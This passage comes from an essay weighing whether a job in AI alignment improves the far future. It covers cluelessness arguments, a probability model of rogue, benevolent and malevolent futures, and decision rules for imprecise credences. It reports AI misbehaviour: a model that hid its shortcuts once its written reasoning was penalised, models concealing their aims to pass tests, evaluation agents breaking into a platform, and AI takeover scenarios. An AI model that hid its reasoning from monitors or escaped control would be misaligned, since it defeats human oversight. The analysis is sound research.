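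If the probabilities differ even slightly, a large *d* can outweigh everything else. If the difference in value is a million units, a gap of one in 100,000 between *p* and *q* adds or removes 10 units, which equals the expected value of the alignment post in the first such example. So it matters a great deal whether the two possibilities are exactly equally likely or merely hard to tell apart.

Robert Jones, posting a question on behalf of the AI model Claude in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's session, tested this with a case from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds coins with a black side and a grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability *x*, another lands grey with probability 1 − *x*. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. Joyce thinks the probability of grey should be exactly one half, although the coin might have any bias. Jones asked why we shouldn't treat the consequences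 nobody has thought of the same way.

DiGiovanni agreed about the urn and accepted that anyone who departs from equal probabilities needs some respect in which the possibilities differ, but denied that this requires knowing a specific pair that differ. In DiGiovanni's view, general reasons are enough, such as the biased way people come to think of some hypotheses and not others. Jones then asked whether such reasons could justify more than a limited spread of estimates. That seems the right question, because a small spread might leave the foreseeable benefits of the alignment post intact.

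A reader of DiGiovanni's summary saw the lack of symmetry as good news, because if discoveries reveal which way estimates are wrong, people can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni has answered a similar objection by saying that new evidence may call for raising an estimate, lowering it, leaving it alone, or changing it in an ambiguous direction. Someone who thinks rational people always have precise probabilities will not accept the last possibility.

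In the running example, the effects of delayed trains plausibly cancel out. The effects of training people don't, because most people who train at the alignment group will go on to work on AI, while most of the verse fellow's students won't. The effects of publishing a method that AI companies can use don't cancel out either. Both are specific reasons to expect the two posts to lead to different futures, even if nobody can yet say which future is better.

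### A series of harder and harder choices

If a full description of success makes the comparison easy and a realistic description makes it hard, there should be cases in between. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) arranges such cases as stations on a railway line to Arbitraryland, where people's c-preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones would be. Passengers want to travel as far as they can without crossing the border, but nobody tells them where it is.

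Buhler names eleven stations, and the table shows seven of them. After the first station, the series assumes that human extinction would be bad and covers only whether each action makes it less likely. Readers who are unsure whether extinction would be bad can substitute an outcome they do consider bad.

| Choice | New source of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Leave alone a button that is certain to make humanity vanish | None, since the description includes the outcome |
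| Stop a hostile superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity | The AI might fail, and the survivors might be better prepared for later dangers |
| Stop the world's best bioengineers from releasing a pandemic meant to kill everyone | Failure is more likely, so the possible benefit to survivors matters more |
| Stop Donald Trump from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia | Humanity would have a decent chance of surviving, and the deaths would fall unevenly across countries |
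| Convince the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | Attention might move away from AI, and rivals might suspect a hostile strategy |
| Try to convince the US government to take the risk of nuclear catastrophe more seriously | The government might become more afraid of Russia and readier to retaliate |
| Build up the AI safety community with no specific target | Nobody has fixed what the new members will do |

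The uncertainty in the second row recurs at later stations. Buhler compares it to putting out small forest fires, which can leave a forest less able to withstand later ones. This concern looks negligible when a superintelligent AI is about to attack, because the attack would probably succeed. It looks more serious for a nuclear war, since the survivors might rebuild a more careful civilisation. Buhler does not discuss the community-building station, so the last entry in the table is an inference from the station's name.

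The verbs in the series also change. "Stop" and "convince" both imply that the action achieves its immediate aim. The first choice that begins with "try" drops this last guarantee, and it is also the first that Buhler tentatively marks as relevant to the real world.

### Unconditional and expansive cluelessness

Buhler uses the series to separate two conclusions. Unconditional cluelessness is the view that nobody is justified in c-preferring one action to another in any situation, however hypothetical. Expansive cluelessness is the view that, in nearly every situation they may face, humans alive today are not justified in doing so. If it is right on impartial grounds not to press the extinction button, the unconditional view is false, but the expansive view could still be true.

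DiGiovanni concludes in writing that "we" are not justified in c-preferring any action to any other, but doesn't specify who "we" are. One of Buhler's readers took this unconditionally and rejected the argument at the outset. DiGiovanni's later remarks, including the concession about Thornley's box, fit the broader reading better. When a reader in Tremlett's discussion asked whether DiGiovanni had ever taken a real action that was c-preferable to an alternative, DiGiovanni answered "I think no", reasoning that effects other than the intended ones dominate on a cosmic scale.

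If DiGiovanni grants that people can compare actions when their understanding is slightly coarse, he must hold that they lose this ability at some greater degree of coarseness. Buhler asks why that border should come before every real choice. The sceptical passenger in the story admits to not knowing where the border is, yet feels sure that it comes well before the first realistic station. The border's vagueness is not itself an objection, since nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap either. But the claim that every real choice lies beyond the border needs an argument, and the series alone neither supports nor undermines it.

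A commenter objected that the clear cases are clear only because their descriptions include the long-term consequences. If the button has a label that reads "guaranteed overall catastrophic consequences", and nobody assumes that the label is true, the case is no longer clear. On this view, what matters is whether someone has stipulated the value of the result, not whether the case is realistic.

Buhler replied with the example of the hostile AI. Nobody knows that the AI would succeed, so the outcome is not fully specified, but stopping it still seems justified because the uncertainty is manageable. The commenter answered that this case is less secure, and that the justification holds only to the extent that people can estimate the long-run expected value of stopping the AI, which perhaps they can't.

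Buhler's reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection, because a comparison can hold despite some uncertainty about the result. But the example still stipulates that the AI wants to kill everyone, that it would probably succeed, and that the person can stop it. A real researcher has to find evidence for each of these. The easy stations show that there is something wrong with unconditional cluelessness, but they provide little support for any actual career choice.

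### Where the alignment post falls

The alignment post probably falls between trying to influence a government and building a community with no specific target. It has a definite project and likely users, so its effects are easier to trace than those of general recruitment. But nobody has identified the system whose hidden aims the project's methods would detect, and the researcher can't know whether detecting them would prevent a disaster or only help a company sell its product.

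The job also includes some community building, because the researcher will train colleagues and make the field look more attractive. DiGiovanni thinks that building people's ability to do good later has the same problems as more direct efforts, since it may have large unintended effects on events that determine the course of the future for a very long time.

The post would be closer to the easy end if a company were about to release a system that had already tried to escape its controls, the researcher had the only test that could show this, no runner-up could run it, and the company had agreed to stop if the test was positive. The choice would then resemble the station with the hostile AI, though an outcome short of extinction would leave more room for the survivors to learn from it. A vaguer project, an equally able runner-up and an employer that releases everything to everyone would move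 the post away from the easy end.

A good record would also help, for example if companies had repeatedly used the group's earlier methods to fix faults and had not used them to build stronger systems sooner. That would be evidence about the next few years. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's session, DiGiovanni saw no reason to expect accuracy about the near term to carry over to the far future with the precision that an impartial comparison needs. On that view, a better record would strengthen the case for the post, but only far more evidence and better concepts could end our cluelessness about how it compares.

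## Work out what alignment work could do in both directions

The researcher's group would try to detect when a language model hides its aims. For this work to make the whole future better, it has to pass two tests. DiGiovanni calls them outcome robustness and implementation robustness, and credits Anni Leskelä with the framework.

Outcome robustness requires that the outcome alignment work aims for, a future in which people keep control of AI, is better overall than one in which they lose it. Implementation robustness requires that the work makes that outcome more likely, and that any net harm from its off-target effects, meaning the consequences it doesn't aim for, does not outweigh the gain.

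People who try to influence the far future often pick a terrible outcome, study its causes, choose an intervention that seems likely to prevent it, and adjust as evidence comes in. DiGiovanni thinks work on AI risk chosen this way has neither kind of robustness.

### A vignette about AI control

DiGiovanni's example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. The alignment post is close to this, since developers could use a test for hidden aims to decide which systems to restrict.

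In the vignette, someone who wants to increase welfare across the cosmos reasons that the future depends on a few factors, such as whether superhuman AI shares human values, and that influencing these factors for the better shouldn't be very hard. Before committing to AI control, they compare it with living a normal life and not working on AI risk.

They first suppose that the work succeeds and has no serious side effects. Humans, rather than AI systems that had disempowered them, would then settle space. They would welcome this if those humans shared their values, but many humans don't, and some human motives look worse to them than those of the AI models they expect companies to build. Humans and AI systems might also differ in how long they reflect before permanently fixing their values, or in how willing they are to cooperate. They guess that these considerations cancel out, but find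 the guess rather arbitrary.

They then ask whether control research would lower the risk of a takeover. It might inspire others to work on safety, but it might also speed up AI progress, make companies complacent, or draw people away from work that would have reduced the risk more. Its largest effect might be on the race between AI developers, which could lead to a war with new weapons of mass destruction. If the war left nobody on Earth able to settle space, an alien civilisation might settle it instead, so judging control research would also require a view about aliens.

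By the end they wonder whether their choices matter to distant agents who reason as they do, and whether the world is a simulation. Readers who give such ideas little weight can ignore them, but the worries about companies and war remain. DiGiovanni uses the vignette to argue that if someone gave the work a single expected value, whether it was positive or negative would depend on arbitrary choices. The vignette isn't meant to prove that there is no reason to work on AI risk.

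### The model and where its sign changes

To make the same point with arithmetic, DiGiovanni sorts possible futures by whose values become locked in, meaning more or less permanently fixed:

- **Rogue**: AI systems that have disempowered people lock in their values and start settling space.
- **Benevolent**: Relatively benevolent people do so.
- **Malevolent**: Relatively malevolent people do so.
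- **Other**: Anything else happens. Civilisation might be destroyed, for example, or might start settling space before anyone's values are locked in.

The effect of the work on expected value is the change in each group's probability, multiplied by the value of a future in that group, and added up over the four groups. Writing Δp for a change in probability and v for a value, this is

Δp(Rogue) × v(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × v(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × v(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × v(Other).

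The four changes must sum to zero, because any probability one group loses goes to the others. In this model, the work affects how likely each kind of future is, but not how good it would be.

| Group | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value of such a future |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Follows from the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
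| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni calls these figures wild guesses and picks three pairs of cases from the ranges. In each pair, changing one or two assumptions reverses the sign of the result. The figures below are in the order Rogue, Benevolent, Malevolent, Other.

| Case | Changes in probability (percentage points) | Values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
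| 1b | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 3b | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In case 1a, a rogue future is worth 0.7, and the work makes it 2 percentage points less likely, which loses 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. The work also makes a benevolent future 1 point more likely, which gains 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A small rise in the probability of a malevolent future subtracts 0.0002, so the total is +0.0058. Case 1b is the same except that a benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.

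This pair is meant to show a failure of outcome robustness, with the human future turning out worse than the rogue one, but the work can do harm even when the human future is better. With the other figures fixed, the work does good only if a benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue futures goes to benevolent ones, and most of the rest goes to futures worth nothing.

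In the second pair, the work lowers the risk of a takeover in one case and raises it in the other. A rogue future is worth 0 in both cases, so the loss comes from replacing other futures worth 0.5. The overall effect again turns negative early. If the probabilities of the two human futures rise as before, the work does harm when it lowers the takeover risk by less than 0.4 points, even though it has achieved its aim of lowering that risk.

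In the third pair, the work lowers the takeover risk by 0.2 points in both cases, but in case 3b four fifths of that probability goes to other futures, perhaps including a ruinous war. The work does good only if more than three eighths of that probability goes to benevolent futures.

Readers who don't believe that benevolent people could do worse than rogue machines can ignore case 1b. The sign still changes in the second and third pairs, where benevolent futures are always better than rogue ones.

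One researcher's effect on these probabilities would be far smaller than 2 percentage points. If we divide every change by 10,000, the net effects shrink by the same factor and keep their signs.

A critic can fairly say that ranges this wide guarantee a change of sign. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session, someone asked whether a probability function belongs in the set as long as nothing rules it out, or only if some consideration supports it. DiGiovanni adopted neither standard exactly, but suggested trying to settle on probabilities as an orthodox Bayesian would, and keeping all the candidates wherever the choice between them seems arbitrary. This leaves a lot to judgement, so a reader who finds it unreasonable to value a benevolent future at only 0.2 will have narrower ranges than DiGiovanni.

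DiGiovanni also assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the four kinds of future vary independently. Case 1b combines a low value for benevolent futures with a fairly high value for rogue futures. That combination may deserve less weight if some discovery about space settlement or digital minds would lower both values.

DiGiovanni invites critics to build a finer model but doubts that it would help, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains many possibilities that nobody has examined. So the model shows how the sign could change, but whether it does depends on the reasons behind the ranges.

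### The case for benefit

The case for the alignment post is a chain of claims. AI systems may become able to take control from people, and some may have goals that give them a reason to. A company can only fix faults it knows about, so a good test for hidden aims would catch some dangerous systems before release. The researcher is slightly more capable than the runner-up, so having them in the post makes such a test slightly more likely or brings it slightly sooner. And the future is better if people keep control.

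Each of the first three claims reduces the expected benefit, but the stakes are so large that even a small change in probability could matter a lot. Greaves and MacAskill, quoted by DiGiovanni, doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only one life per $100,000 in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that this significantly understates how such efforts could backfire.

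Charbel Raphael tries to support the last claim, about outcome robustness, without forecasting the whole future, by arguing that extinction removes the chance to correct mistakes while survival keeps it. For example, if people survive and find that they have been mistreating animals or digital minds, they can stop. On this view, a defender of alignment work only needs to know that having choices is better than having none.

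*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* objects that the argument works only on certain assumptions about the future. Whoever is in charge later would presumably have to be able to work out what is better, want to do it, and have the power to do it. A dictator with advanced AI could remove people's choices as thoroughly as a rogue machine could. Survival also makes it possible to do terrible things on a larger scale, such as taking factory farming to other planets. So anyone who says that keeping the choice open has good consequences overall is still predicting that people will use it well more than badly. Someone could avoid that prediction by valuing humanity's survival for its own sake, but they would no longer be judging the future by how everyone in it fares.

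The argument also fits awkwardly into DiGiovanni's model. In the benevolent futures, people have already locked in their values, so they too can no longer change course. The futures that Charbel Raphael has in mind, where people survive and stay undecided, belong in the "Other" group along with those where civilisation is destroyed. A defender could split that group and argue that alignment work moves probability from rogue futures to those where people survive undecided. This looks like the most promising use of DiGiovanni's invitation, although the defender would still have to explain why we can expect undecided people to do better than machines with fixed values.

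*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) is more pessimistic about outcome robustness. It argues that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive value on balance, and that if this ignorance is severe, reducing the risk of human extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities. Unlike DiGiovanni's conclusion, this one still ranks one kind of work above another. It also concerns extinction, whereas a rogue AI might fill space with minds of its own, in which case preventing a takeover would replace one populated future with another.

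### What current evidence shows

Evidence about implementation is more direct, because researchers can test whether alignment methods change how AI systems behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's AI model. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

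This is encouraging because the training differed so much from the test. Nobody can train a powerful system for every situation it will face, so alignment methods do little to prevent a takeover unless their effects carry over to new situations.

The same experiments show that a good test score can be misleading. Models trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on it but not on separate audits. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

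A mistake at Google is even closer to the researcher's project. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought that the model had improved. The researcher could cite this as a reason to develop tests for hidden behaviour, but it is also a warning about what might happen if companies train models to pass those tests.

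In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, much of the present safety will disappear as models become more capable, unless alignment methods improve.

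These findings are evidence about one quantity in DiGiovanni's model, the change in the probability of a rogue future, and they cover only the first steps by which research might change it. To infer a lower risk of takeover from a better test score, we have to assume that the method will work on far more capable systems, that companies will use it when they are in a hurry, and that it won't encourage them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. The findings are not evidence about how good the different futures would be, or about the risk of war.

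Suppose better evidence convinced everyone that the work never raises the risk of a takeover, so the range for rogue futures shrank from between −2 and +1 percentage points to between −2 and 0. This would rule out case 2b. Cases 1b and 3b would remain, because the work lowers the takeover risk in both. Such evidence would therefore strengthen a necessary part of the argument for alignment work, but it couldn't settle the total.

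### How the work could do harm

**Alignment work could speed up capabilities.** An AI model that does what its users want is easier to sell and more useful to the company's developers, who use it to build the next one. A tool that helps developers understand a model's faults will help them fix those faults faster, including ones unrelated to safety. Powerful systems could then arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. But earlier arrival isn't always worse, because if AI progress stalls while companies keep installing chips, a later breakthrough could run immediately on a huge stock of hardware, and people would have less time to react.

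Safety research can also affect whether a company releases a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will release a system if it puts the chance of a disaster below 5%. It puts the chance at 8% and holds the system back. Then the researcher's group supplies a method that removes some faults, and the company correctly lowers its estimate to 4% and releases the system. The research has made the system safer, but it has also raised the chance of a disaster from 0 to 4%. If the company would have released the system at 8% anyway, the same research halves the danger. Whether the research reduces or increases the danger therefore depends on how the company makes decisions. This is worrying because a company would not bear most of the harm from a global disaster, so it may accept more risk than everyone else would want.

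**False reassurance.** The company in this example had the right estimate. But if the true chance of a disaster were 15%, and the test had found nothing because the model hid its aims, the release would be a much worse mistake. How likely this is depends partly on how AI systems fail. If failures get gradually worse as systems become more capable, each improvement in safety does some good, and companies will notice that problems remain. If systems behave well until they can take over, passing every earlier test proves little, and work that only makes weaker systems reliable could give companies the confidence to build a dangerous one.

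**Drawing attention to powerful AI.** People who warn that AI could become powerful enough to overthrow humanity are also telling investors and governments that it could become very powerful. Early warnings may have helped inspire the founding of companies that now compete to build it. Written warnings may also do harm because developers train models on internet text, which includes many descriptions of how a misaligned AI would behave. A small research group adds little to this attention now that more than a billion people use AI, but its papers and trainees still add something to the field's prestige.

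**Alignment work could prevent small disasters that might have taught people to prevent larger ones**, as in Buhler's comparison with forest fires. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in an investigation published in August. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and in November California sued the company over its safeguards. If alignment work had prevented this break-in but not some greater failure later, people would have faced that failure without the warning.

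This mechanism is probably weak for the researcher's post. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of October 2026, so one fewer warning might not make much difference. A test that catches a model hiding its aims also gives the company a warning without anyone being hurt. The concern is more serious for methods that make faults rarer without showing what caused them.

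**Near-misses.** An AI system with almost the right goals may cause more suffering than one that shares no human values. A system whose goals have nothing to do with living things might kill everyone and never create anyone else who could suffer. One with almost the right goals might keep enormous numbers of people, animals or digital minds in existence but get one important thing wrong, for example by preserving their lives however much pain they are in, without relieving it. Alignment work could therefore increase suffering by turning a complete failure into a near-miss.

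Alignment work could also turn a near-miss into a success, and nobody knows which effect is more likely. A complete failure might also cause suffering, since a rogue system might create suffering minds as tools. This mechanism is the most speculative of the five, but it could outweigh the others for someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

### The dispute over past reversals

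These are the mechanisms people have thought of so far. DiGiovanni expects others to turn up, because new considerations have often reversed people's judgements.

In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session, Ben West asked for the clearest example of such a reversal, where people were confident that an action was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. Early efforts to publicise the dangers of AI didn't seem to qualify, because West guessed that most of the people involved had always thought they might be doing harm.

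DiGiovanni thought this standard too strict. Someone very unsure about an action's effects can judge it good in expectation, learn something new, and then judge it bad in expectation while remaining just as unsure. That would still be some evidence that the first judgement depended on arbitrary choices about how to allow for the unknown. For a case closer to West's standard, DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to make people eat less beef. These look good for animals until one considers that people may eat chicken instead, and more animals may then suffer because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow.

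West replied that people had known about these problems for years. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea. At an effective altruism conference in 2015, someone told West that MIRI, an early AI safety institute, was doing more harm than good for this reason. West had read about the problem with beef in a 2007 essay. On this account, people misjudged the size of the risks rather than being unaware of them.

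West's experience of the movement as a whole supported the same conclusion. In its early years, its members talked a lot about causes and considerations they might have missed. They looked and found a few, but today they seem to discuss mostly a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016. West concluded that they had learned more about how likely various possibilities were, but had discovered few new ones. West allowed that they might have searched badly, or that the next big discovery might not have come yet.

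DiGiovanni answered that many of these were arguably cases of coarse awareness. People knew in outline that publicity could backfire, but gave this too little weight because they had no detailed picture of how it would happen.

We can separate the two explanations by imagining two people in 2012 who both know that warnings about AI might attract people who want to build it. The first, who fits DiGiovanni's explanation, has thought no further. The second, who fits West's, has imagined a rich reader deciding that somebody responsible should build the technology first and starting a company, but thinks this very unlikely. The exchange doesn't show which of them most early campaigners resembled.

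DiGiovanni's answer also makes the argument harder to test. People who make a mistake nearly always lack some detail about how events will unfold, so nearly any mistake could count as a case of coarse awareness. To avoid this, DiGiovanni would have to show that the missing detail caused the mistake, and that people who had the detail judged better.

West's reply also has limits. If experts misjudged a risk they had discussed for years, that is a reason to distrust their present estimates of the other known risks. But it is a more ordinary reason for distrust, and people who learn that they have underrated one sort of risk can correct for this by giving it more weight next time.

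Both sides also rely on examples that came to mind. Reversals make better stories than judgements that turned out well, so the examples may overstate how common reversals are. A fair test would list the movement's important judgements from, say, 2010 and count how many have since been reversed by new considerations. Neither West nor DiGiovanni offered such a count.

A much longer record might favour DiGiovanni. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. West doubted historical examples but agreed that a lack of recent reversals doesn't rule out future ones. But DiGiovanni guessed that people are getting slightly better at judging long-term effects, partly because rapid AI progress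 makes it easier to understand what will govern the far future.

### Whether the movement can learn from its mistakes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, accepts that the AI safety movement has made serious mistakes but draws a different conclusion from them. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, he said that many of its actions had backfired and many had succeeded. He compared the movement to an adolescent organism that learns a great deal from its encounters with the world. What the movement learns may well matter more than the good and harm it has done so far.

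Ngo thinks people could have avoided many of the mistakes by relying less on explicit models of the future. Cooperative instincts, such as honesty, developed because they help groups work together. Someone can reasonably trust these instincts without knowing why they work, much as people a thousand years ago could trust their disgust at rotten food without knowing about evolution or germs.

DiGiovanni replied that the cases are too different. Disgust developed under constant feedback about what keeps a person alive, and people could see that those who trusted it tended to survive. Nobody gets feedback about whether an action improved the far future. Instincts that help small groups cooperate may be no guide to how a movement should act when superhuman AI is on the way.

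Ngo answered that individuals also have to make unfamiliar choices they can't repeat, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. DiGiovanni wasn't sure that the emigrants had good grounds for their choice either, if they were trying to make things go well over a long enough period. This is consistent but a considerable concession, since most people think a family in 1750 could have had good reasons to emigrate, even with their grandchildren's lives in mind.

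DiGiovanni objected that "may well" doesn't establish much about the value of learning from mistakes. The damage already done might equally matter most, or the most important effects might come from decisions made in the near future by people who still don't understand the system they are trying to influence.

Ngo then asked whether a theory of society and politics as good as 20th-century economics would end our cluelessness about founding movements like AI safety. DiGiovanni said no, because founding a movement that improves the far future is too unlike anything such a theory would have covered. In the later session with Tremlett, DiGiovanni was less firm when asked about a good general theory of such movements.

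The researcher can apply some of the lessons in any case. A group that follows Ngo's advice about honesty will tell companies how often its test fails, even when they would rather not hear it. This addresses false reassurance directly, and we can see why without predicting the next century. The group can also ask who used its earlier methods, and for what, before it publishes a new one.

Such habits might change case 3b of the model, where only a fifth of the probability taken from rogue futures went to benevolent ones. The work would have done good if that share had been above three eighths. A group that is honest about its tests might raise the share by making companies less likely to rush into a dangerous race, but it would be hard to know by how much. Honesty about a test's failures also has no obvious bearing on whether benevolent people would do better with the future than the machines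 would.

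## Apply a decision rule to the range of estimates

Because there are serious reasons on both sides, the researcher has a range of expected values for the alignment post, some positive and some negative. They need a decision rule to turn that range into a preference, and the main candidates give different answers for the same range.

### Three rules

Let *P* be the set of probability functions that the evidence allows. EV(A, *p*) is the expected value of an action A according to a function *p* in *P*.

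People who maximise a precise expected value choose one function *p*. They prefer A to B if and only if EV(A, *p*) > EV(B, *p*). This is the orthodox Bayesian rule, and it ranks every pair of actions, though some pairs may tie.

Under maximality, a person strictly prefers A to B if and only if EV(A, *p*) > EV(B, *p*) for every *p* in *P*, and is indifferent if the two expected values are equal for every *p*. Otherwise the person has no ranking and may choose either action. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), the statistician Peter Walley championed this rule, though Robert Aumann had considered it by 1962. If *P* has only one member, maximality gives the same answers as maximising a precise expected value.

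On a graded view, A can be better than B to some degree even when the functions disagree. An entry in the 2026 competition defended this view and used the midpoint rule as a simple illustration. Suppose B is worth 0 on every function, and A's expected value runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*. Then A is better than B to the degree

D = (*u* + *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

D is the share of the range above zero minus the share below it. For a range from −1 to 3, D is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. It is positive whenever the midpoint of the range is positive. D doesn't measure how much is at stake, since a range from −1,000 to 3,000 also gives 0.5.

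### One example under all three rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verse post is worth 0 on every function. A unit of risk is a fixed chance of an AI takeover, such as one in a billion, and preventing one unit is worth 1. The alignment post lowers the risk by *r* units through better tests for hidden aims, and raises it by *h* units through effects such as false reassurance. The evidence is consistent with any combination of *r* from 1 to 4 and *h* from 0.5 to 3.

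A researcher whose best guesses are 2.5 for *r* and 1.75 for *h* gets a precise expected value of 2.5 − 1.75 = +0.75 and prefers the alignment post. Over the full range of estimates, *r* − *h* runs from 1 − 3 = −2 to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so maximality gives no ranking. Under the midpoint rule, the alignment post is better to degree 1.5/5.5, or about 0.27.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The last two rows each change one assumption in the third row.

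| Assumptions | Range | Precise best guess | Maximality | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −2 to 3.5 | +0.75 | No ranking | 0.27 |
| The post also brings a sure benefit of 0.1 | −1.9 to 3.6 | +0.85 | No ranking | 0.31 |
| The net reduction in risk is between 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 to 2 | +1.25 | Alignment post | 1 |
| Preventing a unit is worth between −0.2 and 1 | −0.4 to 2 | +0.5 | No ranking | 0.67 |
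| The verse post is worth between −1 and 1 | −0.5 to 3 | +1.25 | No ranking | 0.71 |

The sure benefit might come from methods that also make medical software more reliable. This benefit raises the precise expected value and the degree of betterness but does not change the verdict under maximality.

In the third row, the researcher has learned that alignment work lowers the risk of a takeover on every allowed function, so maximality now favours the alignment post. It no longer does so if the researcher thinks that a future under human control might be slightly worse than one under a rogue AI (a value of −0.2), or if the verse post has uncertain effects of its own, perhaps because some of its students go on to work in AI.

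The last row assumes that the values of the two posts vary independently. Suppose instead that every function that gives the alignment post 0.5 gives the verse post −1, and that the two values rise together until the alignment post reaches 2 and the verse post reaches 1. The alignment post is then ahead by at least 1 on every function, and maximality favours it even though the two ranges overlap. So knowing only each post's range isn't enough to apply maximality.

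### The case for a single best guess

An obvious objection to the precise rule is that the evidence is just as compatible with best guesses of 2.2 and 2.3 as with 2.5 and 1.75. Using 2.2 and 2.3 gives −0.1, which favours the verse post. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) calls it naive to respond to cluelessness by simply maximising expected value, because this understates how uncertain we are.

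Gregory Lewis defends best guesses in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Lewis thinks someone who gives a sharp number and says they are deeply unsure of it isn't pretending to know more than they do. The arbitrariness of the number may also be worth accepting if people who use sharp numbers make better decisions.

The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets in 2010 to argue that someone who uses a range of probabilities can miss a sure gain. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability for the claim from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Someone who applies maximality to each bet separately may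 turn down both and miss the sure $5. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one bet, because the two expected values add up to $5 and so cannot both be zero or negative.

Lewis adds evidence from forecasting. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any EU member state besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries but answered 10%, mostly because such referendums are rare. None was scheduled, and the forecast earned an error score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across all questions answered, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. People who make snap judgements about complicated matters therefore do better than chance. Someone who thought the evidence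 allowed any probability from 5% to 60% would have had no preference between accepting and refusing an even bet against a referendum, even though the bet would have won.

DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast isn't the same as a random one, so beating chance doesn't show that sharp forecasts are better than imprecise ones. Even if sharp forecasts capture more information about politics, DiGiovanni doubts that the skill extends to the far future. Forecasters' probabilities may also be informative to two decimal places but not to the many more that matter for rare events in the far future.

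The first reply seems weaker than the second. If imprecise forecasters can't say whether an even bet is worth taking, they are leaving out something that ordinary forecasters know. But Lewis's evidence comes from questions that resolve within a year or two. It gives the researcher reason to trust a best guess about whether companies will use a new test, and much less reason to trust one about the value of the next million years.

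Lewis agrees that a donor makes a mistake by thinking about the far future for five minutes, guessing that the effects balance out and moving on. Lewis thinks the problem is that the guess is fragile, meaning that more thought could easily change it. Someone who reached the same estimate after a thousand years of thought could act on it. Under this approach, the researcher would study the largest sources of uncertainty, such as how companies decide when to release a system, before the easier ones. DiGiovanni is less hopeful about such study, because someone who resolves the tractable questions may find that the answer still depends on the intractable ones.

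A more abstract argument uses the complete class theorem. Under certain assumptions, a policy avoids being needlessly worse than some alternative only if it maximises expected value on some probability function. In an online exchange, a defender of imprecise beliefs replied that the theorem doesn't determine which function to use, and that the choices people make under several imprecise rules also fit some function after the fact. The critic of imprecise beliefs accepted the second point for a single choice, but not for a series of choices or a whole set of preferences. Even if the critic is right, the theorem is no reason for the researcher to use 2.5 and 1.75 instead of 2.2 and 2.3.

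### A job at DeepMind

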